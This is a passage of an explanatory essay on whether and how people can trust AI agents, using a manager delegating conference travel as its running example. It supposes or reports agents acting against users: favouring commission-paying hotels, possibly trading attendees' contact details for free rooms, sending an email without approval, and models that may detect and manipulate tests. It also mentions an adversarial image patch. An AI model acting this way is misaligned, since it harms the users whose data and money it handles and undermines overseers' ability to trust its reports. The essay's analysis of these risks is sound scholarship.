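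His distinction between regulating companies and regulating systems is also hard to maintain in practice. A law against selling agents that spend money without approval restricts companies, but an inspector would have to test the agents to enforce it. Schneier himself points out that rules have a drawback as a basis for trust, because they have to leave out most of the context. A health code can keep every kitchen in a city clean without anyone knowing the cooks, but no similar code could settle the choices that the manager leaves to her agent.

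### Who can vouch for an opaque system

Koskinen examines how scientists depend on one another. In a large research project, nobody can vouch for the whole result. A physicist accepts a colleague's measurements because she trusts him not to be fraudulent or careless. She also trusts his judgement about values, such as which risks of error are worth taking. Scientists limit the need for such trust with peer review, training and records that others can check, but they still have to trust the reviewers and record-keepers to be honest. On the view Koskinen describes, this kind of trust is only possible between agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

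Instruments used to fit this view easily. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the designers who do. With many AI systems, the designers don't fully understand the instrument either. Paul Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque when human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything relevant about it. More study would help the biologist understand her microscope, but it could not make an essentially opaque system transparent. According to Koskinen, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for such a system, so its users have no one to trust in the way the biologist trusts the microscope's designers.

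One of her examples is a small printed patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. To a person it looks like a jumble of colours. When somebody put it in a scene, a classifier would report a toaster, whatever else was there. A scientist would notice if her software called a seagull a toaster, but she might well miss an equally serious error that was less absurd.

Koskinen considers two possible solutions. Scientists could test a system thoroughly and rely on it because it passes, as Durán recommends, but they would then depend on something that cannot answer for its mistakes. Or they could regard a scientist and her AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both, but she could not check the system's part of the work or explain it to her colleagues. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how trust works in AI-based science.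 She sees no problem when scientists use AI only to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means.

Her argument depends on how much understanding responsibility requires. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites a visitor, even though she can't know what it is thinking. The visitor can claim damages from her, so she has a reason to prevent bites. But a scientist needs a partner who can explain why a result is right, and this kind of responsibility doesn't provide one. Derived trust requires developers to take responsibility for the harm their systems do and also to vouch for each output. They can already do the first but are much less able to do the second.

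Doctors may end up vouching for the system instead. Suppose Dr Smith, the physician in Hatherley's example, uses an opaque system for diagnosis. Her patient, Brendan, knows nothing about the software, so he believes the diagnosis because she passes it on. If she sees 30 patients a day and needs 6 minutes to check the system's advice on each, she would spend three hours a day checking. Even then, she may miss a mistake that depends on a pattern no human can see in the scan, and Brendan will probably blame her for it.

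It would be fairer to divide the job. The hospital chose the system and can compare its diagnoses with what happened to thousands of patients, which no single doctor can do. The developer knows what data it used in training. Dr Smith can notice when the advice doesn't fit the man in front of her. Brendan's trust in the diagnosis would then depend on several parties, and he would need some assurance that each was doing its part.

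### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues hold that both an assistant and its developer should be competent and aligned with the user, and they ask for evidence at the levels of design, organisational practice and third-party governance. They think users need all three because each has gaps that another can partly fill.

| Level | Examples of evidence | What the manager could learn | What it leaves open |
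|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Safety tests, studies of how people use the agent, monitoring after release | How the agent behaved in the cases its developer tried, and whether its manner makes people trust it too much | Uses that nobody imagined, and encounters with other people's agents |
| Organisational practice | Published principles, risk frameworks, internal test teams independent of the builders | What the developer has promised, and whether anyone there has the job of keeping the promise | Whether the promise will survive commercial pressure |
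| Third-party governance | Audits, standards, laws, ways to complain and claim compensation | Whether someone outside the company has checked, and what she can do if things go wrong | Who is accountable when several companies built the product |

The evidence is most useful when it consists of claims specific enough to be disproved. The manager learns nothing from "We put travellers first", but an auditor with access to the system could disprove a claim such as "The agent never receives information about commissions".

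Manzini and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of a company betraying its customers' trust. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they were running. Outside researchers helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. The case supports the demand for third-party evidence and suggests that outsiders need to see how a product behaves in ordinary use.

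Some outside groups already assess AI developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Grades like these could help a manager choose between developers, but they cover a company's general safety practices, so they won't help her much in judging how its agent picks hotels.

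Third-party governance has particular trouble with what Manzini and colleagues call the problem of many hands. One company may train the underlying model and another may turn it into a travel agent. If the agent books a year of hotel rooms that the customer has no use for, the first company might truthfully say that it could not have anticipated every use of its model, and the second that it had no access to the model's workings. Manzini and colleagues regard even good evidence at every level as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof.

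### The dispute over Anthropic

A current dispute over Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how hard it can be to judge a developer. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

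The organisers cite Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if it lacked those measures. The new version drops the implied promise and turns some of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic kept its existing protections.

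Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. He acknowledges that people could easily have thought the old version was binding.

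Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

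The signatories also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation. In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press, and safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that people read a draft bill as what its author is asking for.

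Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the company's broader case at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading developer can draw others into a "Race to the Top", because rivals copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field and that the company has made many mistakes, but says it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei proposes laws that would require audits and limit the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up.

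Critics and defenders largely agree about what the February policy changed, but disagree about whether the company was being candid or protecting its business. On Katherine Hawley's account of trust, it matters how firm the original promise was. If Anthropic had committed itself to pausing, people who counted on that could reasonably feel betrayed, whereas if it had only announced a plan and left itself a way out, they had relied on a plan that later changed. Anthropic was responsible for much of the confusion, since by Williams and Freund's account it gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it.

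The history of the policy also shows the difference between confidence and trust. Anthropic could rewrite the old version, even though it looked like a binding rule, so anyone who relied on it was relying on Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions since February, the latest in force from July. Anthropic can also end the voluntary pause in releases whenever it likes. A law like the one Amodei proposes would give people grounds for confidence, if the companies it binds did not write its exceptions.

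The manager can't learn much from this about her conference trip. The signatories are worried about catastrophes and concentrated power. Someone could share all of those worries and still have good reason to expect Claude to book sensible flights, or share none of them and have good reason to doubt that it will.

### Situations the developer did not foresee

Suppose the manager has chosen an honest, competent developer that takes no commissions and has passed every audit. On the last night of the conference, a storm closes the airport. A hotel chain offers the agent seven free rooms in exchange for the names and phone numbers of everyone at the conference, which the agent can find in the manager's email. Nobody at the developer anticipated this offer. If the manager could call them, they would tell her the agent should refuse. But she and they are asleep, so what the agent does will depend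 on what its training produced.

The company's good intentions make a good choice more likely, but they can't ensure it. Manzini and colleagues observe that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions as well as their users' goals. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects to be able to argue strongly that its AI systems will not commit sabotage, but that it can't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

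To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the manager is 95% sure that her developer is competent and wants the agent to serve its users. If she is right about that, the chance that the agent handles an unforeseen choice well is 90%. If she is wrong, it is 30%. The overall chance is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

If she were completely certain about the developer, this would rise only to 90%. If her doubts remained but the developer found a way to make its good intentions carry over to new situations 99% of the time, the figure would be about 96%.

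A defender of derived trust could answer that institutions have always employed people with discretion. Schneier says that when he flies, he trusts the airline to supply well-trained and well-rested pilots more than he trusts the particular pilot. The airline's manual may not cover losing both engines over a city, yet passengers still have good reason to expect a sensible decision, partly because of the pilot's training. They also assume that the pilot wants to land safely, if only because she is on the plane. Confidence in the airline therefore includes an assumption about the pilot's aims. Hardly anyone mentions this assumption because it is nearly always true, but people cannot make it about an AI agent.

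The developer could instruct the agent to wake the manager whenever something unusual comes up. This would help in the storm if the agent recognised the offer as unusual, but an agent that saw it as just a cheap way to get seven rooms would have no reason to call. Afterwards, the developer could apologise, retrain the agent and pay compensation. The compensation would cover any rooms the manager had to book, but none of these steps would get the phone numbers back.

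## The view that trust can rest on function or on working together

Even a good developer can't make every choice in advance, so the manager has to trust the agent itself with some of them or take the work back. Several philosophers and engineers think she can trust it without first settling whether it has motives. They still treat trust as more than an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Some explain it by the attitude she takes towards the agent or by the job the agent is for, and others by how she and the agent work together.

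### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A climber does not keep asking herself whether her rope will hold. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, treats this as a genuine form of trust, in which people rely on something and have stopped questioning whether it can do its job. They can trust a rope, an online calendar or another person in this way. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, explains that the attitude combines two dispositions. The truster accepts straight away that the thing will do what she relies on it to do, and she tends to push aside doubts about accepting this.

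Nguyen's account resembles the idea of trust as reduced monitoring, but it deals better with a manager who is too busy to check her agent. Under this account, she doesn't trust the agent if she keeps wondering whether it got the dates right.

Nguyen thinks the attitude is useful because people can do more when they make other people and things part of their own agency. A violinist could hardly play while wondering about her bow. Viehoff suggests that if the bow fails during a concert, the violinist feels something worse than disappointment but less than betrayal. Many failures of trust between people also amount to less than betrayal, as when a student misses an online appointment with a teacher. According to Viehoff, all these cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation. This is true, but it leaves out the teacher's complaint against the student, who, unlike the bow, owes an apology.

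The account also draws the line between trust and reliance in an unusual place. Baier held that Kant's neighbours only relied on him, but on this account they would count as trusting him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. People also sometimes seem to trust a person while still checking on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust is an unquestioning attitude.

Coliva (2025) goes further in *Hinge trust*, arguing that trust is more basic than justified belief. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she describes a stance that people take towards their senses, objects and surroundings before they can form justified beliefs, as when a toddler trusts the floor. This stance is a poor model for the manager's trust, because she can already weigh evidence when she decides whether to sign up for an agent.

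Nguyen's account describes what it is to trust something, but people can take an unquestioning attitude towards things that don't deserve it. Setting doubts aside is sensible with a rope that somebody has inspected, but with a booking agent it could lead the manager to stop looking at the choices she is worst at judging. The rope is also an easy case because its job is simply to hold. The manager needs to know what the agent's job is before she stops questioning whether the agent will do it.

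### Obligations that come with a function

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact's function can give it obligations. A smoke alarm, for instance, ought to sound when there is smoke. It can have this obligation without caring about the people asleep upstairs or having promised them anything.

Meeting this standard is different from having a good track record. A smoke alarm with a dead battery has a perfect record in a house that has never had a fire, but it is no longer disposed to sound when it should.

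On Philip Nickel's account, as Viehoff describes it, a person trusts a system when she is willing to give it discretion over something she values because she expects that it will serve a certain purpose and also that it *ought* to. Nickel developed the account for medical AI. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient can say that it failed to do what it should have done, but she should direct any blame at the designers. Viehoff objects that if blame should be directed at the designers, trust should be too. If you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you were trusting her skill and goodwill rather than the phone.

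Function works well as a standard when it is specific, but a booking agent's function is vaguer, and people may disagree about it. If the developer built the agent to earn commissions, an agent that picks a hotel an hour from the venue is doing what the developer intended. The manager could insist that the function that counts is the advertised one, which was to work for her. By that standard, the agent is untrustworthy even in cities where the hotel with the highest commission is next door to the venue, because it is disposed to choose a worse hotel elsewhere for a higher commission.

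That verdict seems right, and it doesn't require the agent to have feelings. But she can reach it only if she knows what the agent is disposed to pursue, which is what defenders of alignment mean by its motives.

### Two kinds of trust with a common core

Zanotti and colleagues think philosophers should stop looking for a single account of trust that fits both people and AI. They begin by asking what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for. In the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of seven requirements. The others include privacy, fairness, human oversight and accountability, so people can use the phrase to ask for more than good performance.

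They conclude that trust in people and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more that gives some assurance to a person taking a risk. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. An AI system has no moral obligations, so its users should get their assurance from its fairness, reasonable transparency and respect for their autonomy, and from the people who oversee it.

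They do not think every machine needs a special notion of trust. A lift has a limited job and usually responds correctly to its controls, whereas an AI system may work independently on important decisions, in ways nobody can follow. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. If it overestimates the risk, a defendant may receive too harsh a sentence, and if it underestimates it, other people may be harmed.

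It can be hard to separate the ethical element from reliability. Zanotti and colleagues point out that some algorithms for detecting skin cancer perform significantly worse on dark skin. This is unfair, and it also makes the algorithms unreliable for patients with dark skin. Human oversight is a clearer example of an ethical element that goes beyond reliability, since even excellent accuracy would not settle how far a doctor should let the algorithm decide the treatment.

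The comparison with Jessie also makes the assurance sound stronger than it is. If a wasp lands on Jessie's hand, Jessie is still obliged to hold the ladder, although neither of them had thought about wasps. Designers can test whether an algorithm is fair to the groups they have thought of, but the result may not hold for a group they overlooked.

One could instead keep the word "reliance" and add ethical requirements to it. Zanotti and colleagues object that this might encourage people to treat ethics as a technical problem that engineers can solve at the design stage. They also think "reliance" fails to convey that the user is vulnerable. The first objection is reasonable, but the second is doubtful, since a climber who relies on a rope is very vulnerable.

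### What people lose by stretching the word

Ryan and others warn that people who talk about trusting AI may carry over assumptions that only make sense for human beings. Viehoff explains this danger using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are using and the one they use in practice. At a school, for example, staff may think "parent" means a biological parent, but use it for whoever looks after the child. Similarly, the manager might say she trusts her agent and think she means only that it works. She might still assume that it is looking out for her, or blame it for a mistake when she should blame the company that sold it, and the company would benefit from both errors.

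Viehoff takes this warning seriously but does not find it decisive. The confusion may be less common than critics suppose. In research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. Where people are confused, we could teach them a thinner meaning of "trust" instead of asking them to stop using the word.

A narrow definition of trust also has a drawback, because if people cannot trust a machine, they cannot distrust it either. A customer could say only that she has decided not to rely on her AI booking agent. If she said she distrusted it, the company could dismiss her complaint as a misuse of the word.

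But her complaint would also be weaker if everyone adopted a notion of trust with no expectations about how a thing *ought* to behave, because "I distrust this agent" would then mean only that she keeps checking it. Viehoff therefore sees some reason to favour moderate accounts such as Nickel's, which cover machines but still hold that machines ought to serve their purpose.

The argument about distrust shows that the choice of definition has practical effects, but customers may need this particular word less than the argument implies. The manager can also say that the agent is biased towards one hotel chain, or that it spends money without asking, and the company would learn more about what to fix from either complaint.

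### Instrument readings and testimony

A similar question arises about belief. A user who believes a chatbot's answer could be treating it like a thermometer reading, or she could be taking the chatbot's word for it, which philosophers call relying on *testimony*. Philosophers have mostly tried to decide between the two by asking whether a chatbot has what a testifier needs, such as intentions or responsibility.

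*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) focuses instead on what the user does with the chatbot's output. A user treats the chatbot as a testifier if she believes what it has written, and as an instrument if she uses the output as a clue to work out something else.

An instrument can be useful even when its readings are wrong. Suppose someone keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it shows 1:55, the owner knows it is 1:45. This works only if the clock is *stable*, meaning that its output relates to the world in a constant way, and the owner knows how to correct it. A clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless.

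People can treat one another as instruments too. Iizuka imagines a visitor who sees all colours reversed and says the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him long enough can conclude from this that the sky is blue.

Iizuka used ChatGPT in a similar way to translate philosophy into Japanese. In philosophy, a belief is "defeated" when new evidence undermines its justification, but ChatGPT often translated this with a Japanese word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Someone who knows about this error can substitute the right term and keep the rest of the translation. A chatbot's quirks are easier to learn than a person's because you can ask it the same question repeatedly without being rude, and millions of users can share what they find.

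A user who takes the answers at face value needs the chatbot to be right more often, although good judgement can make up for some of its mistakes. Iizuka illustrates this with a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that an answer is true and *b* the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, whether it is true or false. If she believes only the answers she judges to be true, the chance that one of her beliefs is true is

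*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and she judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts are true (0.54/0.58). She also rejects a tenth of the true answers. If she judges correctly only 60% of the time, the figure falls to about 69%. At 50% she is guessing, and her beliefs are no more accurate than the chatbot's answers.

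Nobody knows what value of *b* is realistic. Iizuka points out that falsehoods from a chatbot may lack the signs that people use to spot human errors and lies. People may also treat the chatbot as a person and look for the wrong signs.

The manager could treat her agent either way. If it describes a hotel as "ideal for your team", she could believe it, or she could take the phrase as information about the price because she has learned that the agent uses it for the cheapest hotel within a mile of the venue. She could even learn something from an agent that always recommended the hotel with the highest commission, if she knew it did so. But she has to interpret the output before anyone acts on it. If the agent has already paid for a non-refundable room, her interpretation comes too late.

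### Interdependence

Engineers who study teamwork have tried to design systems that people can correct during a task. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) want robots to be more like interdependent teammates and less like remote-controlled tools or fully autonomous machines. *Interdependence* here means the ways partners depend on one another in a joint task. Johnson and Bradshaw argue that trust between people and machines should also be built on interdependence.

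Some interdependence is unavoidable. The agent cannot check seven people in for an international flight without their passport details. In other cases, the partners could manage separately but do better together. The agent could arrange the taxis by itself, but it would do better with the manager's help, because only she knows that two of her colleagues have stopped speaking to each other.

On this approach, the manager should take each part of the trip and ask who can do it, how well, and what the other could contribute, rather than ask whether she trusts the agent with the trip as a whole. She might leave the search for flights entirely to the agent, share the choice of hotel and keep the decision about whether to cancel for herself.

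*Coactive Design* sets out three requirements for supporting this kind of work.

*Observability* means that each partner can see what it needs to know about the other's situation, knowledge and progress. The agent might show the manager that it is holding seven seats until six o'clock, that it doesn't know whether anybody needs a visa, and that it rejected a closer hotel because of its price. A log of all 900 web pages it visited would contain more information but be much less useful. The agent also needs to observe the manager, for instance by checking her calendar to see whether she is in a meeting and can't reply.

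*Predictability* means that each partner behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it. The manager can plan if she knows that the agent will send an itinerary by Thursday and will always ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket, even if she doesn't know which hotel it will choose. She can then tell her colleagues when to expect the details.

*Directability* means that each partner can influence what the other does. Halfway through the job, the manager could tell the agent to keep the flights but find another hotel, and it would do so without starting again. A stop button would be of little use to her if it worked only after the agent had paid. The agent could also direct the manager by asking her for a decision before a fare expires.

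None of these requirements is about the agent's motives. If the agent starts favouring one hotel chain, the manager can notice this and redirect the agent, whatever the cause. Over several trips she also sees whether it asks when it should and stops when told. This is better evidence than a count of successful trips, because it includes how the agent behaves when something goes wrong.

The manager saves time only if the agent asks her at the right times. Suppose a trip involves 40 choices, each takes a minute to review, and she would disagree with the agent about 4 of them. Checking them all would take her 40 minutes. If the agent brings her 6 choices, including 3 of those 4, she spends 6 minutes and misses one she would disagree with.

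An agent that misunderstood the manager's priorities might ask about six trivial things instead, and one that pursued commissions might leave the hotel off the list. She observes the agent mostly through its reports, so she still needs some reason to believe they are honest and complete.

A feeling of teamwork does not show that a system meets any of these requirements. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 people work with a computer. Those who were told that they and the computer were interdependent came to see it as part of their team. The manager could easily come to feel the same about an agent that she can't observe or redirect.

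### People as handlers

Predictability is a difficult requirement to meet when nobody can see how a system reaches its decisions. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood proposed that people should work with opaque AI systems the way handlers work with dogs. The proposal is mainly about military AI, but it also covers other work where mistakes can kill, such as medicine. Wood thinks simple guidelines are usually enough for systems that can do little harm.

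Dog handlers get to know their particular dog and can often sense when it is likely to misbehave, even though they can't see into its mind. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concedes that trusting an animal does not always mean predicting it well, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

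Handlers also know that training affects how an animal does a job. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object on command, so a record of successful fetches would not distinguish them. But the hunting dog will race after the object with little regard for what is in the way, while the guide dog will first make sure that its owner is safe.

Under the proposal, handlers would start working with an AI system while it was being trained. They would learn what data the developers were using, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. Once it was in use, they would decide when conditions were suitable, halt a strike if it put too many civilians at risk, and bear responsibility for what the system did. After a mission, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood compares an army that buys a finished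 system and hands it to soldiers to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey a stranger.

Wood also wants handlers to regard the system as a teammate, even though it is not an agent in the philosophical sense, or at least not yet. People who think of a system as a hammer won't expect it to do anything unwanted on its own. People who think of it as a dog are more likely to watch it carefully, while still knowing that they are in charge.

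The comparison is good in several ways. Dogs and AI systems can both carry out complicated tasks, act against a handler's wishes and behave unpredictably in unfamiliar places. Dog handlers also show that people can take responsibility for a partner they don't fully understand, as long as they know it well and can decide when to hold it back.

Wood acknowledges that AI systems differ from dogs in important ways. A fault in a networked AI system can spread to many vehicles or weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Dogs make mistakes because they are frightened or overexcited, but an AI system may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or enemy interference. Its mistakes are also more likely to indicate a wider fault. Finally, it is unclear how an AI system could be sincere with its handler, as a dog can.

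Attachment is another problem, because armies want expendable machines and soldiers have become attached even to simple robots. One bomb-disposal soldier came to a repair shop in tears and asked whether the staff could put a robot called "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, although armies use robots to keep soldiers out of such danger. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular program and loading it into a vehicle before a mission, so that the handler could keep the same partner even if the vehicle were lost.

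Language models raise some difficulties that Wood does not discuss. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kelly and colleagues found that a model can also fail one question and correctly answer others that look equally hard. A handler who learned of one such weakness would have little basis for predicting the next. Some of what the handler has learned will also go out of date whenever the developer replaces the model.

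A dog handler also knows what her dog wants. She knows that it will work all afternoon for a tennis ball and abandon a trail if it sees a rabbit, which helps her predict its behaviour in a field new to both of them. Wood's proposal does not require an AI system to be an agent, but its main example is an animal with stable and familiar desires. Long experience with an AI system will be equally useful only if the system's dispositions are just as stable and the joint training reveals them.

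The manager can't attend the training of a model that a company sells to the general public. She could still borrow part of the idea and have the agent plan ten imaginary trips before she gives it the company card. One could include a cancelled flight, and another a colleague whose passport has expired. She would learn more about how it handles trouble than from ten routine bookings.

### Whether a teammate needs a humanlike mind

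Clifford Nass, who had worked on the 1996 experiment, later questioned whether robots could succeed as teammates. In 2007, he and Victoria Groom compared robots with research on successful human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so robots may prove untrustworthy and people will reject them from their teams. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

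Members of a good team understand the task and one another in similar enough ways to anticipate what everyone will need. If the airline could rebook only three of the manager's seven travellers, a human assistant would probably realise that the colleague giving the opening talk should be one of them. Teammates also need a sense of self, because they have to know which part of the work is theirs, recognise their own limits and answer for what they did.

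Language models have considerably weakened the premise about mental models. A current agent could do things that few people in 2007 would have expected of a robot. It could read the conference programme, work out who is speaking first and explain why it put that person on the early flight. If the manager objected, it could discuss the plan and change it.

But an agent that can work out what people want may not do so at the right moment. The Team Agent that shared a colleague's unfinished poster would probably have answered sensibly if somebody had asked it whether people like to show unfinished work.

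The premise about a sense of self has changed less. An agent can write "I" and list its limits, but the list may not match what it does. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent and replace the model behind all of them. When one copy apologises for booking the wrong week, it is unclear what is taking responsibility, or whether the apology will affect what any copy does next time.

Dogs also show that a trustworthy partner doesn't need a humanlike mind. Soldiers trust dogs in combat even though a dog has no humanlike understanding of a war, partly because the dog has a limited job and a handler who knows it well. This arrangement is arguably one of the alternatives to an ordinary team that Groom and Nass had in mind. A booking agent with broad discretion is a harder case because it is supposed to make the choices a thoughtful colleague would make, so it needs to understand what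 people want much better than a dog does.

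## How people trust AI teammates, and what the label changes

The manager's colleagues will form opinions of her agent soon after it arrives, regardless of what would give her good reason to trust it. Psychologists have studied what people base such opinions on, including whether they consider anything besides competence. Other researchers have called the same AI system a tool, a teammate or an employee to test whether the label changes how people treat it.

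### Competence and concern

Studies of human teams often divide trust into two parts. *Cognitive* trust is confidence in a teammate's ability and reliability. *Affective* trust is faith in a teammate's intentions, based on emotional ties and the belief that both teammates care about each other.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, expected people to feel less of both towards an AI. They ran an online experiment with 127 people, about three-quarters of them students. Each participant imagined being the marketing expert in a five-person team organising a new author's book release and tour. Participants read profiles of the other members and heard that the project was going well, then learned that the data analyst had moved to another project. For 59 participants the replacement was an AI agent, and for the other 68 it was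 a person. The two replacements had the same profile apart from the words "AI agent".

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 |

Participants rated the AI significantly lower on trustworthiness and affective trust, but the small difference in cognitive trust could easily be due to chance. People therefore seem able to believe that an AI is good at its job while having less faith in its intentions.

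The experiment made competence easy to judge, because both profiles described the same skills. Participants who had to work out how good the AI was might have trusted it less or more. The sample also doesn't rule out a modest difference in cognitive trust. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from about 0.28 points lower for the AI to 0.20 points higher.

The affective ratings are harder to interpret. For example, participants rated the statement that they could talk freely to their "team members" about difficulties and know that those members would want to listen. Three of the other four members were human in both conditions, so some participants may have been thinking of the humans. That could explain why affective trust was above the middle of the scale even when the newcomer was an AI.

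Georganta and Ulfert also looked for differences in behaviour. Participants chose how the team should divide its tasks and how it should respond when the author wanted a different tour. Letting a supervisor assign the tasks counted as low trust, for example, and deciding together counted as high trust. Participants made similar choices whether the newcomer was an AI or a person, but this is weak evidence that people would treat the two alike. The average score was only 0.58 out of 4, so most participants picked low-trust options whoever had joined, which left little room for a difference to appear. Someone might also want a supervisor to assign tasks because it is quicker. And since the team was imaginary, the choices had no consequences for participants.

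When people do real work, they sometimes depend on an AI more than on a person. In one field experiment, people who made advertisements with an AI agent delegated 17% more work to their partner and made 62% fewer direct text edits than people who worked with a human. Greater trust could explain this, but people may also find it easier to give a dull job to a program than to a colleague who might resent it, and they have less reason to edit text that is already good. People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior, as Everett and colleagues describe with AI moral advisers.

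### Seeing an assistant as a person

Affective trust includes the belief that the other party has your interests in mind. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this belief, called *benevolence*, separately from ability and integrity. In the study, 270 American Reddit users installed a browser extension that added a panel labelled "AI Assistant" to a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants, the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the post's topics and checked its facts. The researchers also chose at random who would see a short explanation of the assistant's output.

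Participants then rated the assistant on scales from 1 to 7. Ability averaged 5.40 and integrity 4.81. Benevolence, or how much people felt the assistant was on their side, averaged 4.14, close to the neutral midpoint.

Mao and colleagues then examined how these ratings were related to how intelligent and how humanlike the assistant seemed.

| Impression of the assistant | Link with ability | Link with integrity | Link with benevolence |
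|---|---|---|---|
| It seems intelligent | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| It seems like a person | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The figures compare users who differ by one standard deviation in one impression but agree on the other. For example, if two users found the assistant equally personlike but one found it one standard deviation more intelligent, that user would rate its ability about 0.65 standard deviations higher. Users who found the assistant more personlike tended to think it kinder, but the links between personlikeness and either ability or integrity are too small to distinguish from zero.

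The strongest link in the table is partly due to overlap between the questions. One item about intelligence asked people to rate the assistant from "incompetent" to "competent", which is nearly the same as asking about its ability. The link between personlikeness and benevolence doesn't have this problem, but it is still only a correlation between answers to the same survey. People who perceive a personality may infer that it is kind, or people who already like the assistant may describe it more generously in every way.

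The features the researchers varied at random had much less effect. Participants who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent or trustworthy. The explanation made no reliable difference either, although a quarter of those who saw it later said there had not been one.

### Acting without permission

People can also judge an agent's integrity by whether it stays within the limits they have set. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They gave it five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5 after each.

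Trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 for four of the jobs but only 3.10 for the email. The students' wish to approve the agent's actions beforehand was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other jobs. When *Assistant or Actor?* asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without checking with them. One had explicitly told it to send the email and still thought it should have shown the draft first.

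The paper calls this reaction *delegation regret*. The user may think the agent did the job well and still wish it had asked first. Eight students felt a milder version of this when the agent planned their schedule and saved the plan as a new file without telling them.

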